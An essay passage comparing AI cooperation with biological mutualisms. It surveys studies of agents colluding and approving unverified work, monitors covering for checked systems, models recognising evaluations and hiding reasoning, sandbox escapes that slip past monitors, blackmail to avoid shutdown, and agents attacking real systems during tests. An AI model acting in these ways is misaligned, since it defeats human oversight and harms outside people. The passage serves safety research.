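Selection may not have caused all of Claude's improvement. New agents often gave more than the survivors they learned from, so donations might have risen even if survival had been random. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how to check for this. Its agents, all built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, did arithmetic and differed only in their standing instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, an altered copy of a successful agent's instructions replaced its own. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In a market that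 charged for longer answers, accuracy fell to 10 per cent.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version in which agents disappeared at random. Accuracy in that version rose from 38 to 67 per cent. The change was not statistically significant, but it could mean that rewriting the instructions improved them even without selection. The agents never knew the payment rules, so they could not have been deliberately adjusting to them, but the donor-game agents knew the rules and that only the richest half would survive.

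### Fishing and free riding

Many of AI agents' failures to cooperate in 2024 seem to have come from a lack of foresight. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had five agents share a lake holding 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents chose their catches privately and then discussed the results. The remaining fish doubled, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, they can fish indefinitely, and each will have 120 tons after a year. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, no fish are left.

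Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake and on two equivalent problems, a shared pasture and a polluted river. Most models never preserved the resource for 12 months. The best, GPT-4o, did so in 53 per cent of runs, and this fell to 33 per cent when a newcomer with instructions to maximise its own profit joined an established group. Agents overused the resource less when they could communicate, and a prompt to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way also helped. Even a selfish agent gains by keeping the lake productive, so agents that emptied it in the first month were not serving their own interests.

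Poor foresight may not be the whole problem, because *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found signs that better reasoning can make agents cooperate less. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents received 20 tokens each and could contribute any number of them to a common project, which multiplied the total by 1.6 and divided it equally. If all seven contribute everything, each gets 32 tokens. But an agent gets back only about 0.23 of each token it contributes, so each does best if the others contribute and it doesn't. In every round, agents could also join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other.

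Agents built on Llama 3.3, an ordinary chat model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in a similar experiment. Agents built on o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, contributed 5.4, and 69 per cent of their choices counted as free riding. The paper's title overstates the pattern, because another reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed about half its tokens at low and medium reasoning settings and rarely or never free rode. Every model preferred rewards to punishments, whereas people punished more often than they rewarded.

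Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed the conflict of interest. They told their agents to maximise the group's revenue, and an agent lost nothing by helping another. The model o3 still reached only 17 per cent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent. Theories about cheating cannot explain such failures, because the agents had nothing to gain by holding back.

### Which mechanisms work on newer models?

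In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of supporting cooperation among six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. One of their four games was a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets nothing.

When a game is repeated, cooperation can score higher than defection. If there is always an 80 per cent chance of another round, the game lasts five rounds on average. Against a partner that stops cooperating for good after one defection, an agent that always cooperates scores 10 points on average. One that always defects scores only 7, with 3 in the first round and 1 in each later round, of which there are four on average.

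In another arrangement, agents got a new partner every round, along with a record of that partner's past behaviour. Agents could also delegate their decision to a mediator, which chose a move based on how many others had delegated to it, or sign contracts that transferred points between players depending on their moves. The agents themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

The table shows the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the agents achieved, averaged over the four games. The last column comes from a simulation in which higher-scoring models became more common.

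| Arrangement | Share of possible gain | After selection among models |
|---|---|---|
| Single round, no support | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' histories included | 23% | not calculated |
| Reputation, own record only | 32% | not calculated |
| Repetition with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 99.9% |

The results in the last column agree well with what biology predicts. Selection drove out the more cooperative models when cooperating brought them nothing, and favoured cooperation when the benefits returned to the models that cooperated.

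Reputation promoted cooperation less well than theory says it can. Agents cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. They also tended to cooperate more when further rounds were less likely, even though a good reputation is worth less then. The two most effective arrangements rely on enforceable commitments, which plants and bacteria do not have. The results therefore give more support to using human institutions as a model than to copying nature.

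The 7 per cent in the first row is poor evidence that the models are selfish, because Tewolde and colleagues told every agent to maximise its own points, and defecting is how to do that in a single round. Gemini 3 Flash defected both with and without its reasoning mode, so reasoning does not explain the difference between cooperative and uncooperative models here.

The 2026 paper *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, when dividing credits between itself and another agent, acted roughly as if it were maximising their combined total. It gave more weight to the other agent's credits when its actions were public, as an agent building a reputation would, but it did not cooperate more with copies of itself than with other agents.

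Models released later in 2026 still have trouble sustaining a shared resource. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) describes a simulated world in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. Cleaning takes effort, but everyone can eat the apples. Most agents cleaned at first, but increasingly left the work to others over successive trials. Groups built on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna cleaned less in later trials and earned less as a result. Claude Opus 5.5 kept both cleaning and earnings high, although its cleaning also declined somewhat. In a second world, where agents had to let apples regrow, Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model to do much better than a simple greedy strategy.

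Sanctions have a mixed record. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents sharing a fishery write their own laws as short computer programs and vote on them. The laws can fine or expel members. When the fishery could not support everyone, agents readily drafted laws that would have saved the group by removing members, but almost never passed them. Unlike a legume, which can cut off a poor nodule by itself, the group needed its members' votes to expel anyone.

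None of these games lets an agent choose individual partners, so they cannot test partner choice. According to *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026), existing systems that choose among agents rank them by capability, cost or past performance. Ranking by performance resembles partner choice in nature if past performance measures what an agent contributed. The paper instead tests whether agents prefer partners with personalities like their own. Such a preference would weaken partner choice as a safeguard, since a cheater could be chosen for its personality.

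### Incentives, imitation or training

An AI agent may cooperate in a game because the payoffs favour cooperation, because human writing about such games describes cooperation, or because its developer trained it to cooperate. These explanations can overlap, since models learn from human writing during training, but they predict different responses to changes in the game.

The simplest control is to disguise the game. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the moves "blue" and "yellow" and never mentions prisoners or crimes in the instructions. This control is weak on its own, because a model might still recognise the well-known pattern of payoffs.

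A stronger control changes the payoffs so that the familiar answer is wrong. Bin Tareaf (2026) did this with 12 models that anyone can download, in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, yet people often reject offers below about a third of the points. Bin Tareaf gave the responder 40 points for rejecting, so the responder should have rejected offers below 40 and accepted offers above 40.

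Only one model, the only one in the group trained to reason, set the right threshold for accepting offers. Qwen3-32B rejected offers of 30 or less but accepted 33 and 37, which is close to the threshold people use in the ordinary game. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including 10 points when it could have had 40. In a repeated dilemma, three of ten models defected in the final round even when they had nothing to gain. The standard analysis in human writing about the game is that defecting in the last round is advantageous, so these models may have been following that analysis instead of the payoffs.

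Bin Tareaf also changed details that should not matter. Listing the two moves in the opposite order cut cooperation by 58 percentage points in one model, and adding an instruction to reason step by step cut it by 99 points in another. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) recommends that researchers make such checks routine, and compares neutral, moral and risk-based descriptions of the same payoffs. Bin Tareaf's models were all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and larger models may be less erratic.

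*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models do more than recall what they have read, since they meet opponents that no text describes, have distinct styles of play, and explain how they are adapting to an opponent. The first argument is the strongest, because different styles could come from different training, and a model can learn to write plausible explanations from the same texts where it learned the moves.

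Training affects how much models cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, labelling the moves with randomly chosen letters and randomising their order. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. These totals are not strictly comparable, because GPT-5 Nano also played other models while Claude Opus 4.6 faced only fixed strategies. But after an opponent had cooperated, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 2 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 93 per cent, so their opponents cannot account for most of the difference. Which developer made a model was a better predictor of how much it cooperated than its size or reasoning ability.

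The models diverged further in the final round, when nobody can retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth of ten rounds and never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that training has made cooperation a goal in itself for the Claude models, but concedes that they may not reason backwards from the end. Gemini's sudden change could come from reasoning about the payoffs or from repeating the textbook answer. Testing with Bin Tareaf's altered payoffs would help to distinguish these explanations.

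### Cooperating with each other, or with us?

In the donor game, the fishery and the prisoner's dilemma, the agents' choices don't affect any people, so even perfect cooperation would not show that the agents were aligned with humans. A model that defects may also be doing what its user wants. Tewolde and colleagues, for example, told agents to maximise their own points.

The mechanisms that support cooperation can work just as well against people. Suppose two companies each use an AI agent to set prices, where keeping prices high counts as "cooperating" and undercutting counts as "defecting". With the payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma above, keeping prices high again earns 10 points and undercutting earns 7. Repetition now helps sustain a cartel, and customers pay higher prices. This fits the definition of collusion in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026),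 in which some agents coordinate to advance their own interests at the expense of others.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines for a simulated year. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the models began coordinating prices by email. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Selling below the minimum would count as a failure on a measure of cooperation among the agents, but real customers would have benefited from the lower price.

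Collusion is most worrying when people rely on one AI system to check another. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports the objection that apparent loyalty between agents may be only a statistical imitation of human behaviour. Even if that is true, a monitor that covers for the system it is checking has still failed, though the cause matters for predicting when this will happen.

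i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) describes cases, documented by the research organisation METR, in which agents gave up their own chances of completing a task to benefit the group. A post on the forum LessWrong, *reward sacrifice in the hugging face incident may generalize*, compares two explanations for such sacrifices. If agents are pursuing a reward for the group, their sacrifices should depend on how much they expect the group to gain, whereas if they are following whatever instructions other agents post, their sacrifices should depend on those instructions and on pressure from recruiters. METR's report seems to contain examples of both.

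The post favours the second explanation and compares the agents to ants, which follow scent trails. Parasitic beetles and slave-making ants exploit this kind of obedience to make ants work for them. If the comparison holds, agents that cooperate readily could also be easy to turn against the people they work for, even if they have no goals of their own that conflict with ours.

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, October 2026) tested what keeps collusion going between pairs of agents built on GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The agents had to verify each other's work under a rule they could not satisfy, and the reward favoured approving the work anyway. Once a pair had begun to approve unverified work, Cahyono changed the conditions.

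Pairs continued to approve each other's unverified work after learning that the reward had stopped, and a penalty had no significant effect. Replacing one partner ended the collusion. Without the reward, the remaining agent still approved some unverified work, but the newcomer never did. When the reward was still in place, the new pair colluded too, even if the newcomer was a different model. A theory based only on current payoffs would not predict that the habit outlasts the reward. The habit persisted through the agents' memory, and erasing that memory ended it every time.

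Repairing the fault that had caused the collusion ended it. The agents then rejected deliberately faulty work as reliably as agents with no history of colluding, even without a monitor to catch them first. At least in this experiment, the agents seem to have colluded to get around a checking task that the fault had made impossible.

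## Which other differences between organisms and AI systems matter?

When Cahyono repaired the fault in the checking task, the agents stopped colluding, whereas a plant can't repair the fungus on its roots. AI systems differ from organisms in many other ways, such as running on silicon, but most of these don't affect whether cooperation lasts. By the test for analogies, a difference matters only if it removes or adds a condition that some mechanism of cooperation needs. Two such differences are people's control over which models have successors and the prospect that AI will stop needing people. Six others also matter, and some of them make cooperation easier.

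### Survivors of many failures

Biologists mostly study the mutualisms that lasted. Suppose that 1,000 partnerships begin, of which 990 are fragile, with a 10 per cent chance of ending in any century, and ten are durable, with a 0.1 per cent chance. After 10,000 years, about nine of the durable ones remain and, almost certainly, none of the fragile ones. A biologist who examined the survivors would put the risk of failure at 0.1 per cent a century, when the risk for a new partnership is nearly 10 per cent.

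The surviving lineages also have safeguards because selection removed lineages without them. Legumes sanction rhizobia because lineages that did so left more descendants than lineages that didn't. This process needs many attempts, and each failure must leave others free to try again. If one attempt has a 10 per cent chance of producing a working safeguard, then 50 independent attempts have a 99.5 per cent chance of producing at least one. Other legumes carry on when one lineage dies out, but if a failure with AI killed everyone or permanently took away their power, nobody could make a second attempt.

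Evolutionary trees correct part of this bias because they record failed partnerships that left survivors, such as the seed plants that lost their root fungi. They can't record a partnership that destroyed both sides, which is the kind of failure people most want to know about with AI.

However, people can learn from a failure and add safeguards, whereas natural selection can produce safeguards only by eliminating those that lack them. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running a cybersecurity evaluation when AI agents took action against real people who had nothing to do with the task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute then paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran and reconsidered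 their design. By 1 October it could resume most of its work.

People can learn much about large failures from small ones only if both are of the same kind. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about later ones. If more capable systems fail in new ways, people have had fewer relevant trials than the number of past incidents suggests. This shortage of trials therefore makes cooperation harder mainly where the first serious failure could be irreversible.

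### Exact copies

Copies of an AI model have identical weights, and some organisms come close to this. Irish farmers grew Lumper potatoes from pieces of tuber, so the plants were almost genetically identical, and few resisted the blight that arrived in 1845. Similarly, a flaw in a popular AI model is present wherever the model runs.

Partner choice is weakened most, because it requires partners that differ in quality. A customer who compares ten assistants built on the same model is largely comparing copies of one partner. Sanctions can have the same problem. Pea plants restrict a poor nodule by comparing it with better ones, which is impossible if all the nodules are equally poor.

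Copying also makes it less effective to have one AI system monitor another, a practice that AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) calls typical. Suppose that three monitors each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions. If their errors are independent, only one harmful action in 1,000 gets past all three. If they are copies with the same blind spots, one in ten may still get past them.

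Partner fidelity, by contrast, works better among copies, as it does when a single clone fills a host. If only one AI lineage served a community, and that lineage grew as the community prospered, no rivals would share in the growth that its help produced.

The same closeness could lead copies to help each other evade human control. Relatedness between exact copies is 1, so under Hamilton's rule selection would favour help between them whenever the benefit exceeded the cost. This applies only if selection acts on whatever makes the copies help each other. Favouring copies is not yet a general pattern either, since GPT-5.6 Sol was no more cooperative with its own copies than with other agents.

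A defender of the biological comparison can point out that the similarity between copies of an AI model also has benefits. A test of one copy is informative about all of them, and a repair can reach every copy, whereas a plant that sanctions one nodule gains no information about bacteria it has yet to meet. People can also choose monitors from different developers.

Both points are sound, but copies of a model don't always act alike, and different models sometimes do. In AISI's July incident, the agents attacked real targets in only a few runs, so someone who checked a few of the others would have found nothing wrong. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5, the Anthropic model responsible, often attacked again, and models from other developers gave similar results, so switching to another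 company's model might not have removed the fault.

### Months against years

Rhizobia can divide several times a day, while a soybean plant produces seed once a year, so the bacteria can evolve much faster. The plant can still cope with new cheating strains because it doesn't need to evolve a new response to each one. It can restrict an idle nodule's oxygen within 48 hours. For sanctions to work, the host therefore has to respond quickly compared with how fast its partner's behaviour changes, and how fast either of them evolves matters much less.

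AI developers replace their models within months, but a law can take years. Suppose a regulator needs two years to write a rule against the faults of today's model, a new model appears every six months, and each new model keeps 80 per cent of its predecessor's faults. When the rule takes effect, only about 41 per cent of the faults it addresses remain, and it covers none of the faults introduced since.

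A soybean plant lives less than seven months, so it must detect a bad nodule sooner than that to respond. An AI developer can take that long to notice a problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into outside computer systems during tests. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. One case dated from January 2026, but Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, missed it, and the company found it only in August.

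The best reply is that AI can speed up the human side too. After finding the January case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Correction can also become faster. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten known faults, including deception and flattery. An agent could test a method by training the target model for about half an hour. The agents' best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had trained, and they outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

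All ten faults already had public benchmarks, so the agents had a score to improve, but a fault that nobody has noticed has no benchmark. Having Claude search Claude's own transcripts also brings back the problem of shared blind spots. Although AI can shorten the technical work, it can't make rival companies or legislatures agree sooner on what to require. The difference in speed is therefore most harmful to sanctions that depend on such agreement.

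### Recognising a test

Sanctions and partner choice both depend on detecting what a partner contributes, which is harder if the partner can tell when it is being checked. In December 2026 AISI reported that in 96 per cent of the runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives this figure and also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning after learning that they were being monitored.

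A model that considers whether it is in a test may behave as it would have otherwise. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring an effect. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity linked its awareness of the test to a specific choice it made, compared with 32 per cent for the earlier Claude Opus 5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about how much these choices changed, or in which direction. The model might have been more careful than usual, or it might have taken risks because it thought the consequences were not real.

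Suppose, as a worst case, that a badly aligned model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and misbehaves in 20 per cent of the runs in which it doesn't. If it never suspected a test, it would have about an 11 per cent chance of getting through ten runs without misbehaving. If it suspected one in 96 per cent of runs, that chance would rise to about 92 per cent, and evaluators would need about 278 runs to bring it back down to 11 per cent.

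Deceptive signals are common in mutualisms too. Many orchids have the scent and colours of flowers that produce nectar, but offer insects none. One species of fish resembles a cleaner fish and bites the larger fish that hold still to be cleaned. Rhizobia that fix no nitrogen can still send the chemical signal that admits them to a root. Genuine cleaner fish bite their clients less when other potential clients are watching, which is the nearest parallel to an AI system recognising a test.

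Hosts limit the damage from false signals by responding to something harder to fake. A legume responds to how well its nodules work throughout the season and has no separate test that a cheating strain could recognise. A strain that fixed nitrogen whenever the plant was monitoring it would therefore have to fix it all the time. Deception in nature also tends to change slowly. An orchid can't alter its disguise when an insect starts to avoid it, whereas an AI model may work out what a particular evaluator is looking for during a single task.

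People can copy the legume by judging AI systems on their results in everyday use. This works for a translation or a computer program that somebody can check. It does not protect against a rare and severe harm, which would become visible only after it happened.

One can also argue that a suspicious model is safer. If it can't distinguish tests from real use and suspects a test nearly everywhere, it should behave well nearly everywhere, like a cleaner fish that always has an audience. In its constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to act, Anthropic asks for the same conduct whether or not the model thinks anyone is observing it.

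The July incident counts against relying on a model's suspicion that it is being tested to keep its behaviour good. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were simulated. The thought that it was in a test accompanied worse behaviour. That mistaken belief can't fully explain the attacks, because the model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

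### Inspection and retraining

By-product benefits, partner fidelity, partner choice and sanctions all sustain cooperation by making it benefit the helper. A plant has little alternative, since it can change what a fungus receives but cannot redesign the fungus. Developers can change a model's weights, so they may be able to make a model behave well regardless of what it gets in return.

The clearest evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which tested models in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option in an average of 22 per cent of cases across three such tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing very similar temptations reduced this only to 15 per cent. When the examples also gave ethical reasons for the refusal, the rate fell to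 about 3 per cent.

In another set of training examples, which looked nothing like the tests, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, with nothing at stake for itself. Training on 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice brought the rate down to about 1 per cent. Reaching that rate with examples resembling the tests took some 85 million tokens. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the rate was 19 per cent.

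Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving admirably, which lowered the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Improvements of this kind persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape behaviour. A plant cannot change how a rhizobium behaves without changing what the rhizobium stands to gain, but this training made blackmail less frequent even though the threat would still have served the model's goal in the test.

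Whether a model is aligned depends on whether such training holds up in new situations. Kutasov and colleagues say that their tests cover a limited set of scenarios and that their methods would not stop a model from learning to game its rewards if training encouraged it. They also found that training on cases like the test improved the test score without improving results on a separate audit, so it could hide misalignment instead of removing it. Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts come from Anthropic, seven months apart, and they are compatible if training that generalises well is possible but still hard to achieve.

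The easiest way to inspect a model is to read the reasoning it writes down, but Lindsey warns that models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. According to 凤凰网, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any steps, could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested could solve problems that would take about 6 minutes.

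Watching a model's actions is not a full substitute. In another AISI experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, a restricted computing environment, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards refused in 64 per cent of runs. When it went ahead, it escaped unnoticed 45 per cent of the time, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. These escapes made up about 16 per cent of all its runs. But the monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions. In the technical report on this work, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening faster than they expected.

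Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. Anthropic's team once aimed to understand neural networks completely, but Lindsey describes a move towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had already made. People can therefore detect more of what happens inside an AI model than a plant can detect inside a fungus, but they can't yet identify the model's motives reliably.

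A defender of the biological analogy has two answers. The first is that hosts sometimes do change their partners internally, as the cell did with its mitochondria. The second, which is harder to dismiss, is that someone must have a reason to inspect and retrain the model. A company will pay for careful training if customers, courts or regulators make neglect expensive, and may economise on it if they don't. The company's good conduct probably depends on payoffs even if the model's doesn't, and people can apply sanctions and partner choice to companies.

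### Numbers and welfare

The partnership between chickens and people is very successful as measured by fitness, and it is stable because a farmer who lets the flock die loses money. Yet a broiler chicken usually lives for about six weeks, and breeders have selected for such rapid growth that many birds have difficulty walking. The chickens fare badly even though the mutualism is working as it should.

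Biologists who study trees and fungi don't need to separate fitness from welfare, because a tree has no view about how its life is going. For people, either can rise while the other falls. An AI system that helped couples have only the children they wanted might lower human fitness while doing what people valued. A system that raised the birth rate by cutting people off from work, friends and contraception would raise fitness, but few people would want it. In Lo and Zhao's model, "enough" helpful AI means enough for the human population to survive, which doesn't settle whether people would enjoy their lives.

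A prisoner's dilemma has the same structure whether its payoffs measure fitness or whatever people value, and a sanction works the same way in both cases. But when the payoffs measure what people value, the analogy also requires that what an AI system or its developer gains depend on the welfare of the people the system affects. Customers pay poultry farmers for meat, so a farmer's income need not depend on how the birds feel. Likewise, if users pay for an AI system because it holds their attention, its developer can prosper while the users' lives get worse.

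People, unlike chickens, can complain, bargain and leave. This important difference gives some hope, and it is why Civic AI asks whether a community could leave an AI system in practice. But these options protect people only while they have somewhere else to go, and relying on a system for work, advice or income makes leaving harder.

| Difference | Causal condition affected | Direction |
|---|---|---|
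| Known mutualisms are survivors, and humanity may have few trials | Removes the many attempts by which every mechanism evolved | Harder where a failure can't be undone |
| Exact copying | Removes differences between partners, which partner choice and some sanctions need; strengthens the return to the helper in partner fidelity | Harder for partner choice; easier for partner fidelity, testing and repair |
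| AI changes faster than institutions respond | Weakens the prompt response that sanctions need | Harder, especially where the response requires wide agreement |
| AI can recognise a test | Weakens the detection that sanctions and partner choice need | Harder |
| People can inspect and retrain AI | Adds a way to change conduct without changing payoffs | Easier, as far as training holds in new situations |
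| Mutualism concerns fitness, and alignment what people value | Adds the condition that AI's gains depend on people's welfare | Harder |
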